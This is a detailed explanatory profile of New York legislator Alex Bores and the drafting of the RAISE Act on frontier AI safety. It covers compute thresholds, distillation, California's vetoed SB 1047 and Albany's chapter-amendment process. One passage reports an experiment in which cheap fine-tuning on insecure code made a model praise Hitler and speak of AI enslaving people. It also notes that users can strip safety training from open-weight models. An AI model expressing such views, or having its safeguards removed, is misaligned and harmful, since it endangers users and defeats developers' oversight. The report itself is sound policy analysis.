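# Alex Bores and New York's RAISE Act: his technical background, the drafting of the bill and the coalition behind it

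## The RAISE Act, its author and the setting in Albany

Alex Bores is a Democrat who represents a district on the East Side of Manhattan in the New York State Assembly, the lower house of the state legislature. He took his seat in January 2023, after working at technology companies for nearly a decade and earning a master's degree in computer science. He and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, a Brooklyn Democrat, wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and to report dangerous incidents to the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after negotiations that brought it close to SB 53, a California law from the same year, as Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) explain in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*. It takes effect on 1 January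 2027. Bores's degree became part of the debate because many people, including legislators, doubt that legislators understand AI well enough to regulate it. Nathan Labenz interviewed Bores in spring 2025 for *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He gave that doubt as one reason the United States had no law on the most advanced models, and introduced Bores as "perhaps the tech savviest and friendliest legislator the industry could hope for".

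Labenz also called Bores the only Democrat in New York's state government with a computer science degree. Bores corrected him, saying he had been the first and was glad he was no longer the only one.

### How a frontier model is trained

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable and costly of its time. Most of the well-known ones are large language models, which produce text and computer code. Such a model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to get an output. The weights are random at the start of training. The training program takes a stretch of text, hides the next word and uses the current weights to compute a probability for every word that might come next. It then measures how far this prediction was from the real word, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have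 reduced the error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. It repeats this across trillions of words. A model that predicts text well enough can also answer questions and write software, and developers then train it further on good answers and on tasks whose results they can check.

All of this is arithmetic, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each word fragment in the training text. A model with a trillion weights (10^12) that trains on 17 trillion fragments therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or about 10^26. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than three thousand years for that. Twenty thousand such chips running at full speed would need about two months, which is why only very rich companies train models this large.

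The RAISE Act sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, but in the podcast Bores repeatedly misspoke and said "10^26 parameters". The model in the example above has 10^12 parameters, so the literal reading would be absurd. Labenz used "flops" (floating-point operations) for the same number, and the two men understood each other.

Legislators would prefer to regulate capability directly, but there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is, especially before it exists. Compute is easier to measure, because a developer knows the figure when it plans the training run and an outsider can estimate it from the number of chips and the weeks they ran. Compute has also tracked capability fairly well. Since about 2020, researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its size, training text and compute grow together. And because compute costs money, a high threshold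 exempts small firms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the California and New York bills kept that figure and added a minimum training cost.

Training compute is an imperfect stand-in for a model's ability, and it gets less accurate over time. Engineers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations, and a model can also gain ability by working longer on each question after training, which a count of training operations leaves out. Bores mentioned in passing that, by his reckoning, OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models of late 2024, fell below 10^26 operations. OpenAI has not published the number, but if he was right, the threshold missed a model that almost anyone in the field would have called frontier.

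Knowledge distillation makes the same problem worse. A developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains a smaller model to reproduce them. This second training run is cheap because the strong model's developer has already paid for the hard part, so a law that counted only operations would cover the strong model but miss the smaller one. The concern became concrete in January 2025, when models from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed close to the best American ones. DeepSeek had reported a cost of about six million dollars for the training run behind them, and OpenAI accused it of training on OpenAI's outputs. The version of the RAISE Act that both houses passed, which the New York State Senate published as *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defines distillation as any supervised technique that uses a larger model, or its output,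 to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

The other choice that complicates regulation is whether to publish a model's weights after training. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers use the model over the internet can watch for abuse, refuse requests and withdraw the model. If it publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run, study and change the model, and the company cannot take it back. Academics and small companies value this freedom highly. Changing a model is cheap compared with making one. Labenz described an experiment, to which he made a small contribution, in which researchers spent about $25 to give an OpenAI model extra training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to express admiration for Hitler and talk of AI enslaving people. It was available through a company's paid service, so the company could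 have intervened. When the weights are published, no company is in a position to intervene, and a user can train away the safety behavior that the developer put in.

### SB 1047

One bill had already failed because of these difficulties. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. Its final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The developer of such a model had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling, in certain ways, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and could not punish employees who reported dangers. The attorney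 general could sue over violations.

Start-up founders and their investors feared that the duties would apply to them, if only because they built their products on larger companies' models. Wiener responded by adding cost thresholds, including one of $10 million for firms that retrain another company's model. Meta and some academics said the bill would end open-weight releases because developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers, so Wiener limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls. He had less of an answer for opponents who objected in principle to holding developers liable for what other people did with their models. Well-known scientists called the bill technically naive. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep learning group, argued that the legislature had made a basic mistake by regulating a general technology rather than its harmful uses. Supporters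 pointed out that the big laboratories had already voluntarily committed to much of the testing the bill would require.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected in his veto message that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on even basic uses of a large model, without considering whether the system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if evidence supported it, and did not base the veto on the argument that only Congress should act.

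The start-ups' and Governor Newsom's objections to the California bill were hard to satisfy together, because raising the threshold to spare small firms would make a new bill more open to Newsom's objection. Bores, who says he began by working through the public criticism of the California bill, kept the focus on the largest developers. MLex, a regulatory news service, described the New York bill as modeled on the vetoed one.

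### How a bill becomes law in New York

According to Ballotpedia's *New York Legislature*, the legislature in Albany has 150 Assembly members and 63 senators, all elected for two years, and Democrats control both houses and the governor's office. Staff of the Legislative Bill Drafting Commission, who have specialized legal training, normally draft the bills, though interest groups sometimes bring in text from their own lawyers, according to the New York State Senate's brochure on lawmaking.

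Most important bills have a sponsor and a number in each house. Bores sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly as A6453, and Gounardes sponsored it in the Senate as S6953. The New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary* marks them as the same bill. Both houses can work on a bill at once, but they must pass identical text before it can go to the governor. Sponsors can amend a bill as often as they like, and each amended printing gets a letter, so A6453 became A6453-A and then A6453-B. Once one house has passed its version, the other can substitute that version for its own and vote on it, according to the New York City Bar Association's glossary, *New York State Legislative Process*.

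A new letter on a bill's print number can mark anything from a minor correction to a major change. The A printing of the RAISE Act, which the New York State Senate keeps online, required a yearly outside audit and protected employees who reported dangers. The B printing removed both provisions.

Each house sends a new bill to a committee on its subject, and often then to others. Many bills never leave committee. Those that do must normally be available to members for three legislative days before a vote, but the governor can waive the wait with a "message of necessity". Bills also face a June deadline, which Bores says was the 17th in 2025. Open States' *A 6453* (2025) and *S 6953* (2025) show that much of his bill's progress came shortly before the deadline. The Assembly referred the bill to its science and technology committee on 5 March, but the first amended printing did not appear until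 16 May. The B printing appeared in both houses on 9 June. On 12 June the Senate passed it, and the Assembly substituted the Senate's bill for its own and passed it the same day.

After a bill passes, it usually takes months to reach the governor. The legislature formally presents bills to her, but in practice she asks for them in batches, the easy ones early and the contentious ones last, as the good-government group Reinvent Albany describes in *The Bill Passed*. One reason for the delay is the number of bills. The legislature passed 839 in 2023. Another is that the governor's staff use the time to consult supporters and opponents, who get a second chance to shape the result. Once a bill arrives, the governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and if she does nothing it becomes law. If it arrives in the last days of December, she has thirty days, and the bill dies if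 she does nothing. The RAISE Act reached Hochul on 9 December, and she signed it on the 19th, one day before the deadline.

The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house but hardly ever tries. Bragg and Mellins (2024) noted in *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* that Democrats had held veto-proof majorities for three sessions without once using them. The governor therefore has a strong bargaining position in December, which she uses to obtain chapter amendments.

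Before his bill had passed either house, Bores described to Labenz how a New York governor can sign a bill after agreeing with its sponsors on later changes. For example, the governor tells the sponsors that she likes a bill but wants four changes, they offer two, and the two sides settle on three. She signs the bill as it stands, with a memo recording the agreement, and early in the next session the legislature passes a second bill that makes the changes. Bores told listeners that this was peculiar to New York, but he overstated the contrast by saying that governors everywhere else could only sign or veto. The governors of New Jersey, Virginia and Illinois, among others, can return a bill with proposed changes. New York's practice is unusual because the governor signs the bill before the legislature changes it.

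He presented it as an advantage for a law about fast-moving technology, because the sponsors could still adjust the text if AI changed between June and December. For example, he said he would adopt a better definition of a frontier model if industry and academia agreed on one. It was also an argument for recruiting supporters, because people who disliked a clause could support the bill in June and expect another round of changes.

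Others in Albany are more critical of the practice. Bragg and Mellins found that Hochul had amended about one in seven of the bills sent to her, twice the rate of her predecessor, Andrew Cuomo. The governor, the legislative leaders, the sponsors and their staffs negotiate the amendments in private. After a real estate lobby objected, Hochul's office got the public database removed from a bill meant to reveal who owns limited liability companies. Reinvent Albany said it would have preferred a veto. Hochul says the amendments show a respectful relationship with the legislature and that members should negotiate with her before they pass hundreds of bills in a week. State Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal, who sponsored the company-ownership bill and later co-sponsored the RAISE Act, took the practical view that an amendment is better than a veto and that a sponsor can come back later for the rest.

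Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* explains that the agreement is not legally binding and that the original text remains the law until the governor signs the second bill, though the group knows of no case in which a chapter amendment failed. Hochul followed the usual form with the RAISE Act, writing in her memo that she was signing "on the basis of this agreement". The amending bill appeared on 6 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), which the law firm updated after the signing. In the meantime the June text was the law, and its duties were due to begin ninety days after her signature, in March.

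## Studies, software jobs and first Assembly term, to 2024

Bores was involved in politics before he worked in software. He grew up on the Upper East Side, part of which he now represents, and his father was a union member who worked in television sports production. When Bores was eight, his father's employer locked the union out in a dispute over health care, and Bores joined his father on the picket line. His official biography, the New York State Assembly's *Alex Bores*, calls this the best education he ever received. In 2008 and 2009, before college, he handled constituents' problems for City Council member Jessica Lappin.

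Bores earned his first degree, in industrial and labor relations, from Cornell University in 2013. The subject is a social science, made up largely of labor law, economics and the study of unions. At Cornell he campaigned against sweatshops and won a seat on the university's board of trustees. He then worked for about a year as a consultant at Cornerstone Research, a firm that prepares economic analysis for lawsuits, before taking his first technical job.

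### Palantir and two start-ups

Palantir Technologies sells software that joins an organization's scattered records so that analysts can search them together. Its founders included Alex Karp and Peter Thiel, a billionaire who later backed Donald Trump, and the CIA helped fund it early on. Bores started there as a data scientist in November 2014, and by the time he left in March 2019 he was among the small group in charge of its federal business, according to City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026). In between he led projects, and for his last two years his title was U.S. government lead. He usually describes his time there as almost five years, though it was four years and four months.

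Bores gave the fullest description of the work during his first campaign, in *One-time Exec at Controversial Tech Giant Enters Dem Assembly Race*, published by the neighborhood news site East Side Feed. He said he had helped the Justice Department pursue big banks over their part in the 2008 financial crisis, and had worked to stop "pill mills", clinics and pharmacies that hand out opioids without a medical reason. Investigators commonly find pill mills by comparing records to spot pharmacies that dispense far more than would be expected for their area. He worked with another contractor on monitoring epidemics for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and on getting better supplies to hospitals for the Department of Veterans Affairs. He also negotiated with other companies over the prices that agencies paid.

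His campaign video also described a cybersecurity project. Hackers whom American officials linked to China had stolen the background-check files of millions of people with security clearances, and Bores said his own file was among them. He said he "jumped in" and built software to help the government defend itself. *Alex Bores*, a later profile by NewDEAL Leaders, a network of Democratic state and local officials, credits him with helping the Justice Department solve violent crimes in New York City and working with three Manhattan district attorneys.

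Nearly all of this comes from Bores or from the kind of biography that subjects usually supply themselves. The agencies are plausible customers, since Palantir sold to many parts of the federal government, but the descriptions do not distinguish what he programmed from what he managed or sold. When East Side Feed asked him about the privacy risks of such work, he replied that, as far as he knew, none of it had combined data from different customers.

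After Palantir he joined Merlon Intelligence, a company since closed, which sold banks software for catching money laundering and which City & State describes as an AI company. Bores ran its commercial division and served as acting general manager. In 2020 he moved to Promise, a start-up that arranges relief and interest-free payment plans for people who owe money to utilities and local governments. He first headed its customer and data work, then became president of its transportation and tax practice. In 2022 he said he had worked with four states during the pandemic to help 50,000 people keep their heat and water on. *Alex Bores*, a later biography on the Family Online Safety Institute's site, gives a larger figure of 50,000 families.

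He also earned a master's degree in computer science from Georgia Tech, specializing in machine learning. Ballotpedia's *Alex Bores* dates the degree to 2020, after he had left Palantir. He worked at technology companies from late 2014 to 2022, about eight years, which he describes as nearly a decade.

### The patents, and how close he came to large models

In a post on X about the opponents who had singled him out, Bores mentioned his master's degree, his time in technology and "two patents". *Alexander Bores*, a page on the inventor-ranking site Patent Leaderboard, lists two patents under that name in New York, both owned by Palantir. The patent office granted number 11,210,349 in December 2021 and number 11,636,162 in April 2023, years after he had left the company. Both have the same title and list seventeen inventors, so they very probably protect two versions of one invention.

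The invention concerns searching large collections of documents. A search program answers quickly because it has prepared an index in advance that records where each term occurs, like the index at the back of a book. When people edit the documents or add notes while others are searching, every change puts the index out of date, and rebuilding it for a very large collection is slow.

Schwartz, Bores and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-database document search system architecture*, described a way around this. Their system applies templates to documents to create "objects", such as a person or a company, and links between them. Each search covers both the main database's index, which is fast but slightly out of date, and a second database that holds only the changes since the index was last rebuilt. The system periodically writes those changes into the main database and rebuilds the index, so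 users never have to wait for a rebuild.

This is useful database engineering, but it has little to do with training a neural network. Each patent lists seventeen names, so the records don't show how much of the design was his.

In March 2025, a City & State reporter asked Bores how his background had helped him write AI legislation. He answered that he had helped develop and deploy early versions of the technology, which were "not anything like what we're on the frontier of now" (*Meet the computer engineer-turned-lawmaker crafting New York’s AI regulations*).

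The dates support his account. OpenAI announced GPT-2, the language model that first drew wide attention to the company's text generators, in February 2019, a month before he left Palantir. GPT-3 came out in 2020, the year of his master's degree. It had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion word fragments. At an estimated six operations per weight per fragment, its training took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. The threshold in the RAISE Act is about 300 times higher. Only a handful of companies have trained a model with that much computation, and he worked for none of them.

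A master's student in machine learning studies, on a small scale, the same training procedure used in very large runs. That is enough to follow a technical argument about compute or distillation and to notice when a definition makes no sense, but it gives no experience of the problems particular to those runs or of testing a model for dangerous abilities. In the City & State interview, Bores put as much weight on his commercial experience as on his technical experience. He said he knew how technology companies think, how their internal processes run and what their economic incentives are, and that he had seen rules "written in a way that's impossible to comply with". His jobs support that claim better than any claim to expertise in frontier AI, because he had spent years selling software to government agencies and banks, which work under detailed rules.

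### Why he left Palantir

Palantir also worked for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Bores says he left because of that work. His reason for leaving became a political issue once he ran for office, especially after Trump returned to the presidency in 2025 and expanded deportations. City & State (2026) reported that attack advertisements in the 2026 congressional race tied Bores to those deportations.

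Bores's account has stayed broadly consistent. In 2022 he told East Side Feed that he had never done any of the ICE work, had objected to it internally, and had quit "when they made the decision to renew" the contract without the safeguards he was recommending.

His campaign spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, gave City & State more detail in January 2026. She distinguished ICE's Homeland Security Investigations, which deals with crimes such as drug and human trafficking, from its Enforcement and Removal Operations, which handles deportations. Cass said that Palantir had worked on trafficking cases during the Obama administration, and that Bores made plans to leave when it became clear that the company would also let the deportation division use its software. She said that he gave up an offer of stock options and declined to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and that he had refused a government request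 to add immigration work to a Justice Department contract he was working on.

City & State compared this with the dates. ICE was a Palantir customer before Bores arrived in 2014. The company said early in Trump's first term that it would not work with the deportation division, but in 2017 The Intercept reported that the division had access to a case management system Palantir had built for ICE. People inside and outside the company were calling for an end to the contract well before he left. He stayed until March 2019, having already lined up the job at Merlon. ICE renewed the contract that August.

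The renewal came about five months after Bores left. Cass says Bores thought in advance that it was likely. That is believable, since a company usually knows its intentions before it signs, and a manager in its federal business would have been well placed to hear of them. But Bores himself made a stronger claim in 2022, that the decision had already been made when he quit. He told City & State only that he had conversations with colleagues about his objections. Critics can fairly ask why he stayed so long after the public reports. He says he kept away from the work and argued for limits on it.

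On 13 February 2026, Laura Nahmias of Bloomberg News reported conflicting accounts of how Bores left Palantir. Bloomberg Law also ran the article, as *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (2026). Bores disputed those accounts and maintains that he resigned over ICE. The claim in the title does not establish why he left.

### The 2022 election

Dan Quart, who had represented the 73rd Assembly district since 2011, gave up the seat in 2022, and Bores entered the Democratic primary early that year. He was already a district leader, a minor elected post in the local party. He told The Cognitive Revolution that in his jobs he had always been "downstream of policy", often trying to fix its results with software, and wanted to help design it. Friends had pointed out that he could leave the legislature after a term or two if he disliked it, but could not choose when the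 seat would next open.

Four other candidates were running: Adam Roberts, a member of the Democratic state committee; May Malik, a former deputy commissioner in the mayor's office for immigrants; Kellie Leeson, who had worked with refugees; and Russell Squire, who chaired the local community board. By March, Bores had raised the most money, according to Our Town's *Alex Bores Plans to Tackle Politics Like He's Tackled Tech* (2022). He won the June primary, which usually decides a Manhattan seat, and then the general election in November.

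Bores campaigned on schools, mass transit, gun violence, keeping people in their homes and renewable energy, not on AI. His main technology proposal was a digital privacy law like those in California and Virginia, which would require companies to tell customers how they share their data and let customers delete it when they leave a service. New York still had no such law in spring 2025, when he told The Cognitive Revolution, incorrectly, that it was in the minority of states without a comprehensive privacy law. Only about twenty states had one.

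Bores's district runs roughly from 34th Street to 93rd Street and is, he says, the wealthiest in the state, though two-fifths of its renters spend more than a third of their income on rent. He doubted that a poll of his constituents would put AI near the top of their concerns. When he mentioned his background, they tended to thank him and say they were terrified and did not know what to do. He took this as a sign of general unease, and it gave him considerable freedom, because voters wanted someone to deal with AI and had few fixed views on how.

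### The first Democrat with a computer science degree

During the campaign Bores told voters that he would be the first Democrat with a computer science degree. He recalled to City & State that the usual response was "So what?" OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks after the general election, and he said nobody had given him that answer since.

The claim appears in several forms. Our Town wrote in 2022 that Bores would be the only Democrat with such a degree if elected. NewDEAL Leaders describes him as the first Democrat with one elected in New York "at any level". FOSI's biography still calls him the only New York Democrat in elected office with one, although Bores corrected Labenz on that point in spring 2025.

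The FOSI wording is therefore out of date by his own account. "First" is doubtful too, because George Alvarez, a Bronx Democrat, won his Assembly seat in the same November 2022 election and took office the same month as Bores. Published biographies of Alvarez report that he graduated in computer science in the Dominican Republic. If they are right, neither man was first, unless foreign degrees do not count.

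The claim is also hard to check for offices "at any level", because New York has more than 1,500 cities, towns and villages, each with elected officials, as well as counties and school boards. It is safer to say that Bores was one of very few elected Democrats in the state with a computer science degree, and the one who made the most political use of it.

### Bills on cloud computing, inventions and provenance

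Bores's office resolved more than 325 constituent cases in his first two years, according to his official biography. He also passed a bill that created twenty judgeships to reduce the state's trial backlog. His technology bills in the same period were modest.

One bill encouraged state agencies to use cloud computing, renting computers and storage from a company over the internet instead of buying and running their own. This lets an agency add capacity within minutes when demand rises, for example when thousands of people apply for a benefit in the same week. The bill drew directly on his work experience, and he argued that it could help government deliver services faster.

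Bores copied a long-standing California rule exactly in a bill on employees' inventions. Technology companies often put a clause in employment contracts that gives them ownership of anything the employee invents, even at home and in an unrelated field. Bores thought this discouraged people from founding start-ups. The New York version, which became law in September 2023, makes such a clause unenforceable when it covers an invention that the employee developed entirely on their own time, without the employer's equipment or trade secrets. The employer can still claim inventions that relate to its business or planned research, or that result from the employee's work for it.

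According to Bores, the technology industry supported the bill even though it limited what companies could demand. Companies already had to follow the rule in California, so an identical one in New York gave them no extra work, and they most disliked having a different rule in every state. He told The Cognitive Revolution that California had adopted its version nearly a decade earlier, but the state enacted it in 1979, so companies had had more than forty years to get used to it. The episode was therefore a rather easy test of copying another state's law, which works best when that law has been in force long enough to become routine. No state had a law on frontier models to copy after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

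He used a similar approach for fake images and recordings, but borrowed an industry standard, C2PA. It is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. C2PA attaches a verifiable record of origin to a file, so unlike detection software, it doesn't have to keep up with every improvement in the software that makes fakes.

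When a camera that supports the standard takes a picture, it calculates a hash, a short string of digits that depends on all the data in the picture and changes if even one pixel does. The camera writes the hash into a small statement with other facts, such as the time and the type of device, and signs the statement with a secret key. A certificate from an organization that viewers' software trusts connects the key to the camera's maker. When someone opens the picture, their software recalculates the hash, compares it with the one in the statement and checks the signature. If a forger has altered the picture, the hashes differ. If the forger has also altered the statement, the signature check fails because the forger does not have the key. An editing program that follows the standard adds its own signed statement that points back to the first, so the file contains a record of its history.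 An AI image generator can also sign a statement that it made the picture.

Bores told City & State that such a system lets you "prove what is true", but a valid signature shows only who vouched for a file and that nobody has altered it since. A camera will also sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a fake image on a screen. The record is also easy to remove, since a screenshot doesn't copy it and many websites have stripped such data from uploaded pictures.

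Bores accepts that the scheme depends on very wide use. He said 90 or 95 percent of people would have to tag their content before everyone would instantly distrust a picture without a tag. A rough calculation can assume that one picture in a hundred is fake and that fakes never carry a valid tag. If 5 percent of genuine pictures are tagged, about 1 percent of untagged pictures are fake, so a viewer learns almost nothing from a missing tag. If 95 percent are tagged, about one untagged picture in six is fake, which is a good reason for caution, though most are still genuine. If a tenth of all pictures were fake, about two in three untagged pictures would be fake with 95 percent of genuine ones tagged.

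The calculation also supports his reason for legislating. The first company to tag its pictures bears the cost and gains little, because viewers have not yet learned to expect a tag. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others. A legal requirement or incentive could get them all to act together. He had two provenance bills before the legislature by March 2025, early in his second term.

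### Three questions for sorting AI bills

By then Bores had introduced more than half a dozen AI bills. He explained them to both City & State and The Cognitive Revolution by asking whether each bill was optimistic or pessimistic about AI, whether it dealt with the near term or the long term, and whether it covered one specific use or AI in general. He counted harms that are already here, such as discrimination or invasions of privacy, as near term, and risks that have not arrived or are only beginning to appear as long term.

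The three questions give eight possible combinations, and he thought most state legislators were working in only two of them, with bills that were pessimistic, near-term and either specific or general. He had one himself, a consumer protection bill that followed a 2024 Colorado law and covered companies that use AI in decisions with serious consequences for people. He classed it as near-term and general, and as pessimistic only in the sense that it called for some guardrails. He expected a rival bill from State Senator Kristen Gonzalez to move faster.

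One of his other bills would make developers disclose what types of data go into a major AI system, including copyrighted work and personal information. Another would strengthen people's rights over their name, image and likeness. He wrote it after the actress Scarlett Johansson objected in 2024 to an OpenAI voice that sounded like hers. OpenAI replied that the voice belonged to another actress and was not an imitation.

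Another bill required Bores to know how developers test their products. Companies look for weaknesses in a system by red teaming, or deliberately trying to make it misbehave. A company that wants to know whether its image generator can produce sexual images of children has to try to make it do so, and a successful test may itself break the law. Bores proposed a shield from liability for such tests, alongside stronger provisions against the images themselves. Without the shield, a ban might have made it legally riskier to run tests that help prevent these images.

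Bores said he was optimistic about AI in the near term, because he thought government and schools were making too little use of existing tools, but worried about the long term if research continued without guardrails. When City & State asked whether regulation could be optimistic, he compared AI to uranium, which can be used in a bomb or a power station, though he conceded that the analogy was imperfect.

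The scheme is simple, and many bills fit it badly. The provenance bills, for example, address a present harm by building something whose benefits would take years to appear. The scheme was mainly useful for pointing to an area that few other legislators had entered, the long-term risks of the most advanced models. In March 2025, Bores had two bills in that area. One would make developers strictly liable, so a company would have to pay for harm its system caused even if it had been careful. The state would not need to tell companies how to make their models safe, because each would have a financial reason to work that out for itself. Under liability alone, though, a company pays only after the harm, and a large enough disaster could cost more than the company is worth. The other bill, the RAISE Act, set out what developers had to do beforehand.

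## Drafting the RAISE Act, summer 2024 to March 2025

Bores started on the RAISE Act before California had finished with SB 1047. In a November 2025 interview, Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025), he said he wrote a first draft in August 2024 and another in December, published the bill in March 2025 and amended it in May and June. The California legislature was still debating Wiener's bill in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it at the end of September. Bores's first draft could therefore respond to the start-ups, investors and academics who had publicly attacked SB 1047 for months, but not to the governor's objection that small, specialized models might be just as dangerous as large ones.

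### What prompted the bill, and who helped

In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* (October 2025), Bores traced the bill to promises that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023. He said the companies had not lived up to the spirit of those promises, because they were not doing the right safety checks and were releasing models without public safety cards, which report a developer's test results. He described this as a potential market failure, in which companies that have to meet quarterly profit targets or raise money have a strong incentive to cut corners. A legal minimum would counter that incentive. In *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, published by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, he said the bill largely copied those commitments and others that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

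He had been less critical of the companies in March 2025, when he told City & State that most of them were already mostly in compliance with the bill. Both statements can be true if companies usually keep their promises but are tempted to break them under pressure. He gave The Cognitive Revolution the example of a company that is two months behind in the race and decides to skip a test.

Bores says he wrote the first draft, but it is less clear who helped him with the text. He told Tech Brew that his degree meant he "wasn't intimidated in diving into the issues", and that one of his former employers, an AI start-up that later went under, had worked with early transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The advocacy group Encode supported the bill, and the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours credited it with helping to pass the RAISE Act in an interview with Encode's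 founder, Sneha Revanur. But when Revanur described being in the room while legislators settled the details of a bill, she was talking about California, where outside groups can act as cosponsors. On the day Bores introduced his bill, an advocate posted *NY State Has a New Frontier Model Bill* on the forum LessWrong and hoped that earlier advocacy had helped. Neither the interview nor the post names anyone who wrote part of the bill.

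Some of the advice came from critics. In October 2024 Tech:NYC, the trade group for New York City's technology companies, addressed its complaints about SB 1047 to lawmakers in Albany in *What New York Can Learn from California's AI Safety Bill Failure* (2024). It singled out the "kill switch", the requirement that a developer be able to shut its model down, as extremely burdensome and as proof that regulators misunderstood how the technology worked.

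MIT Technology Review saw an unpublished draft of Bores's bill shortly before the January 2025 inauguration, and its article also ran in Government Technology as *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*. Bores had kept the safety plans, outside audits and employee protections. He had dropped the kill switch, a new state body called the Board of Frontier Models, a public computing cluster for research, and a definition of "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for well-resourced hackers. The March text kept the idea behind that term by requiring developers to protect their models against "sophisticated actors", which Bores said meant any capable foreign state. In Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmaker set to unveil AI safety bill*, he described the bill as "simplified and streamlined" but aimed at the same problem.

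Dropping the board made the bill shorter and gave opponents of new agencies less to object to, but the board would also have approved updates to the definitions. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047 had warned that a threshold nobody could update might eventually cover routine models while missing smaller ones that gained worrying abilities through more efficient training. Under the RAISE Act, only the legislature could change the numerical thresholds, by passing another bill.

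### The companies' red lines

Bores sent the August draft to five or six major AI laboratories and asked for red lines, meaning copies marked up with the changes they wanted. He revised the bill, circulated it again in December and received another set. Some groups gave him "very substantive engagement", he told Transformer. Others, including venture capital groups in California, chose not to comment on the drafts, and he said they were now among the most vocal opponents spending money to defeat the bill.

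Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that he accepted probably 95 percent of the public critiques of SB 1047 and incorporated probably 90 percent of what the industry sent him. The laboratories do not appear to have published their red lines or a count of their own, so outsiders cannot check his estimates. The closest available account of the companies' position also comes from Bores. At a conference in early June 2025, he said in *Frontier Model Safety* that no individual company had publicly opposed the bill, but that many big companies were "privately really pushing back against it".

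That is compatible with his 90 percent, because a count of comments weights a corrected definition the same as a request to delete a central clause. A company could have nine of its ten changes accepted and still oppose the bill because of the tenth.

The 95 percent figure has a similar weakness. Bores answered many of the specific complaints about SB 1047, such as those about the kill switch and the fear that start-ups would have to comply, but he did not accept the objection in principle that lawmakers should regulate particular uses of AI and leave the models alone. A spokesperson for Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and had opposed SB 1047, repeated that objection to MIT Technology Review without commenting on the draft. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group that supports accountability for large models, objected instead that a bill limited to catastrophes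 would not address harm that workers and communities already suffer. Bores had other bills for some of those problems and wanted this one to stay narrow.

### Which companies the introduced text covered

Bores introduced the bill in the Assembly on 5 March 2025, and New York State Senate records show that Gounardes introduced the Senate version on 27 March. The official printing of the bill has seven pages, the last nearly empty, though Bores later guessed that it ran to about fifteen. The definitions take up more than two pages and determine which companies have any duties under the bill.

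The bill as introduced defined a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, the same figures as in SB 1047. The definition also included any model made by applying knowledge distillation to a model that met those two conditions.

Most of the duties apply only to a "large developer", meaning a company that has trained at least one frontier model with a compute cost above $5 million and has spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. In May 2025 Bores thought the number of large developers was still in single digits, or perhaps just into double digits.

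The distillation clause looks like the work of someone who follows the field closely. MIT Technology Review's description of the earlier draft mentions only the test of operations and cost, but the clause was in the March text, after DeepSeek's models caused alarm in January. Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that it was largely a response to DeepSeek, and the LessWrong post called it the biggest difference from other bills in the style of SB 1047. It also partly answered Newsom's objection about small models. The clause covered small models with the abilities of large ones only when a rich company made them, whereas a lower threshold would have brought in small companies.

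In the interview, Bores described the $5 million figure as part of the definition of a distilled frontier model, but in the bill's text it is part of the test for a large developer. The difference affects the biggest laboratories, which often distill their best models into smaller versions that are cheaper to run. By his description, a distillation that cost $1 million would fall outside the bill no matter who made it. Under the text, it is a frontier model, and a company that already qualifies as a large developer must meet the bill's requirements for it too.

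The table applies the bill as introduced to the kinds of company Bores and Labenz discussed. It assumes all spending went on frontier models unless otherwise noted.

| Developer | Has a frontier model? | One above $5 million? | More than $100 million in total? | Large developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model that cost $150 million and took more than 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
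| Twenty distillations of a frontier model at exactly $5 million each | Yes | No | No, exactly $100 million | No |
| Twenty distillations of a frontier model at $5.1 million each | Yes | Yes | Yes, $102 million | Yes |
| A start-up with one $6 million distillation of a frontier model and $60 million spent in all | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A cheap model distilled from a model below 10^26 operations | No | No | No | No |

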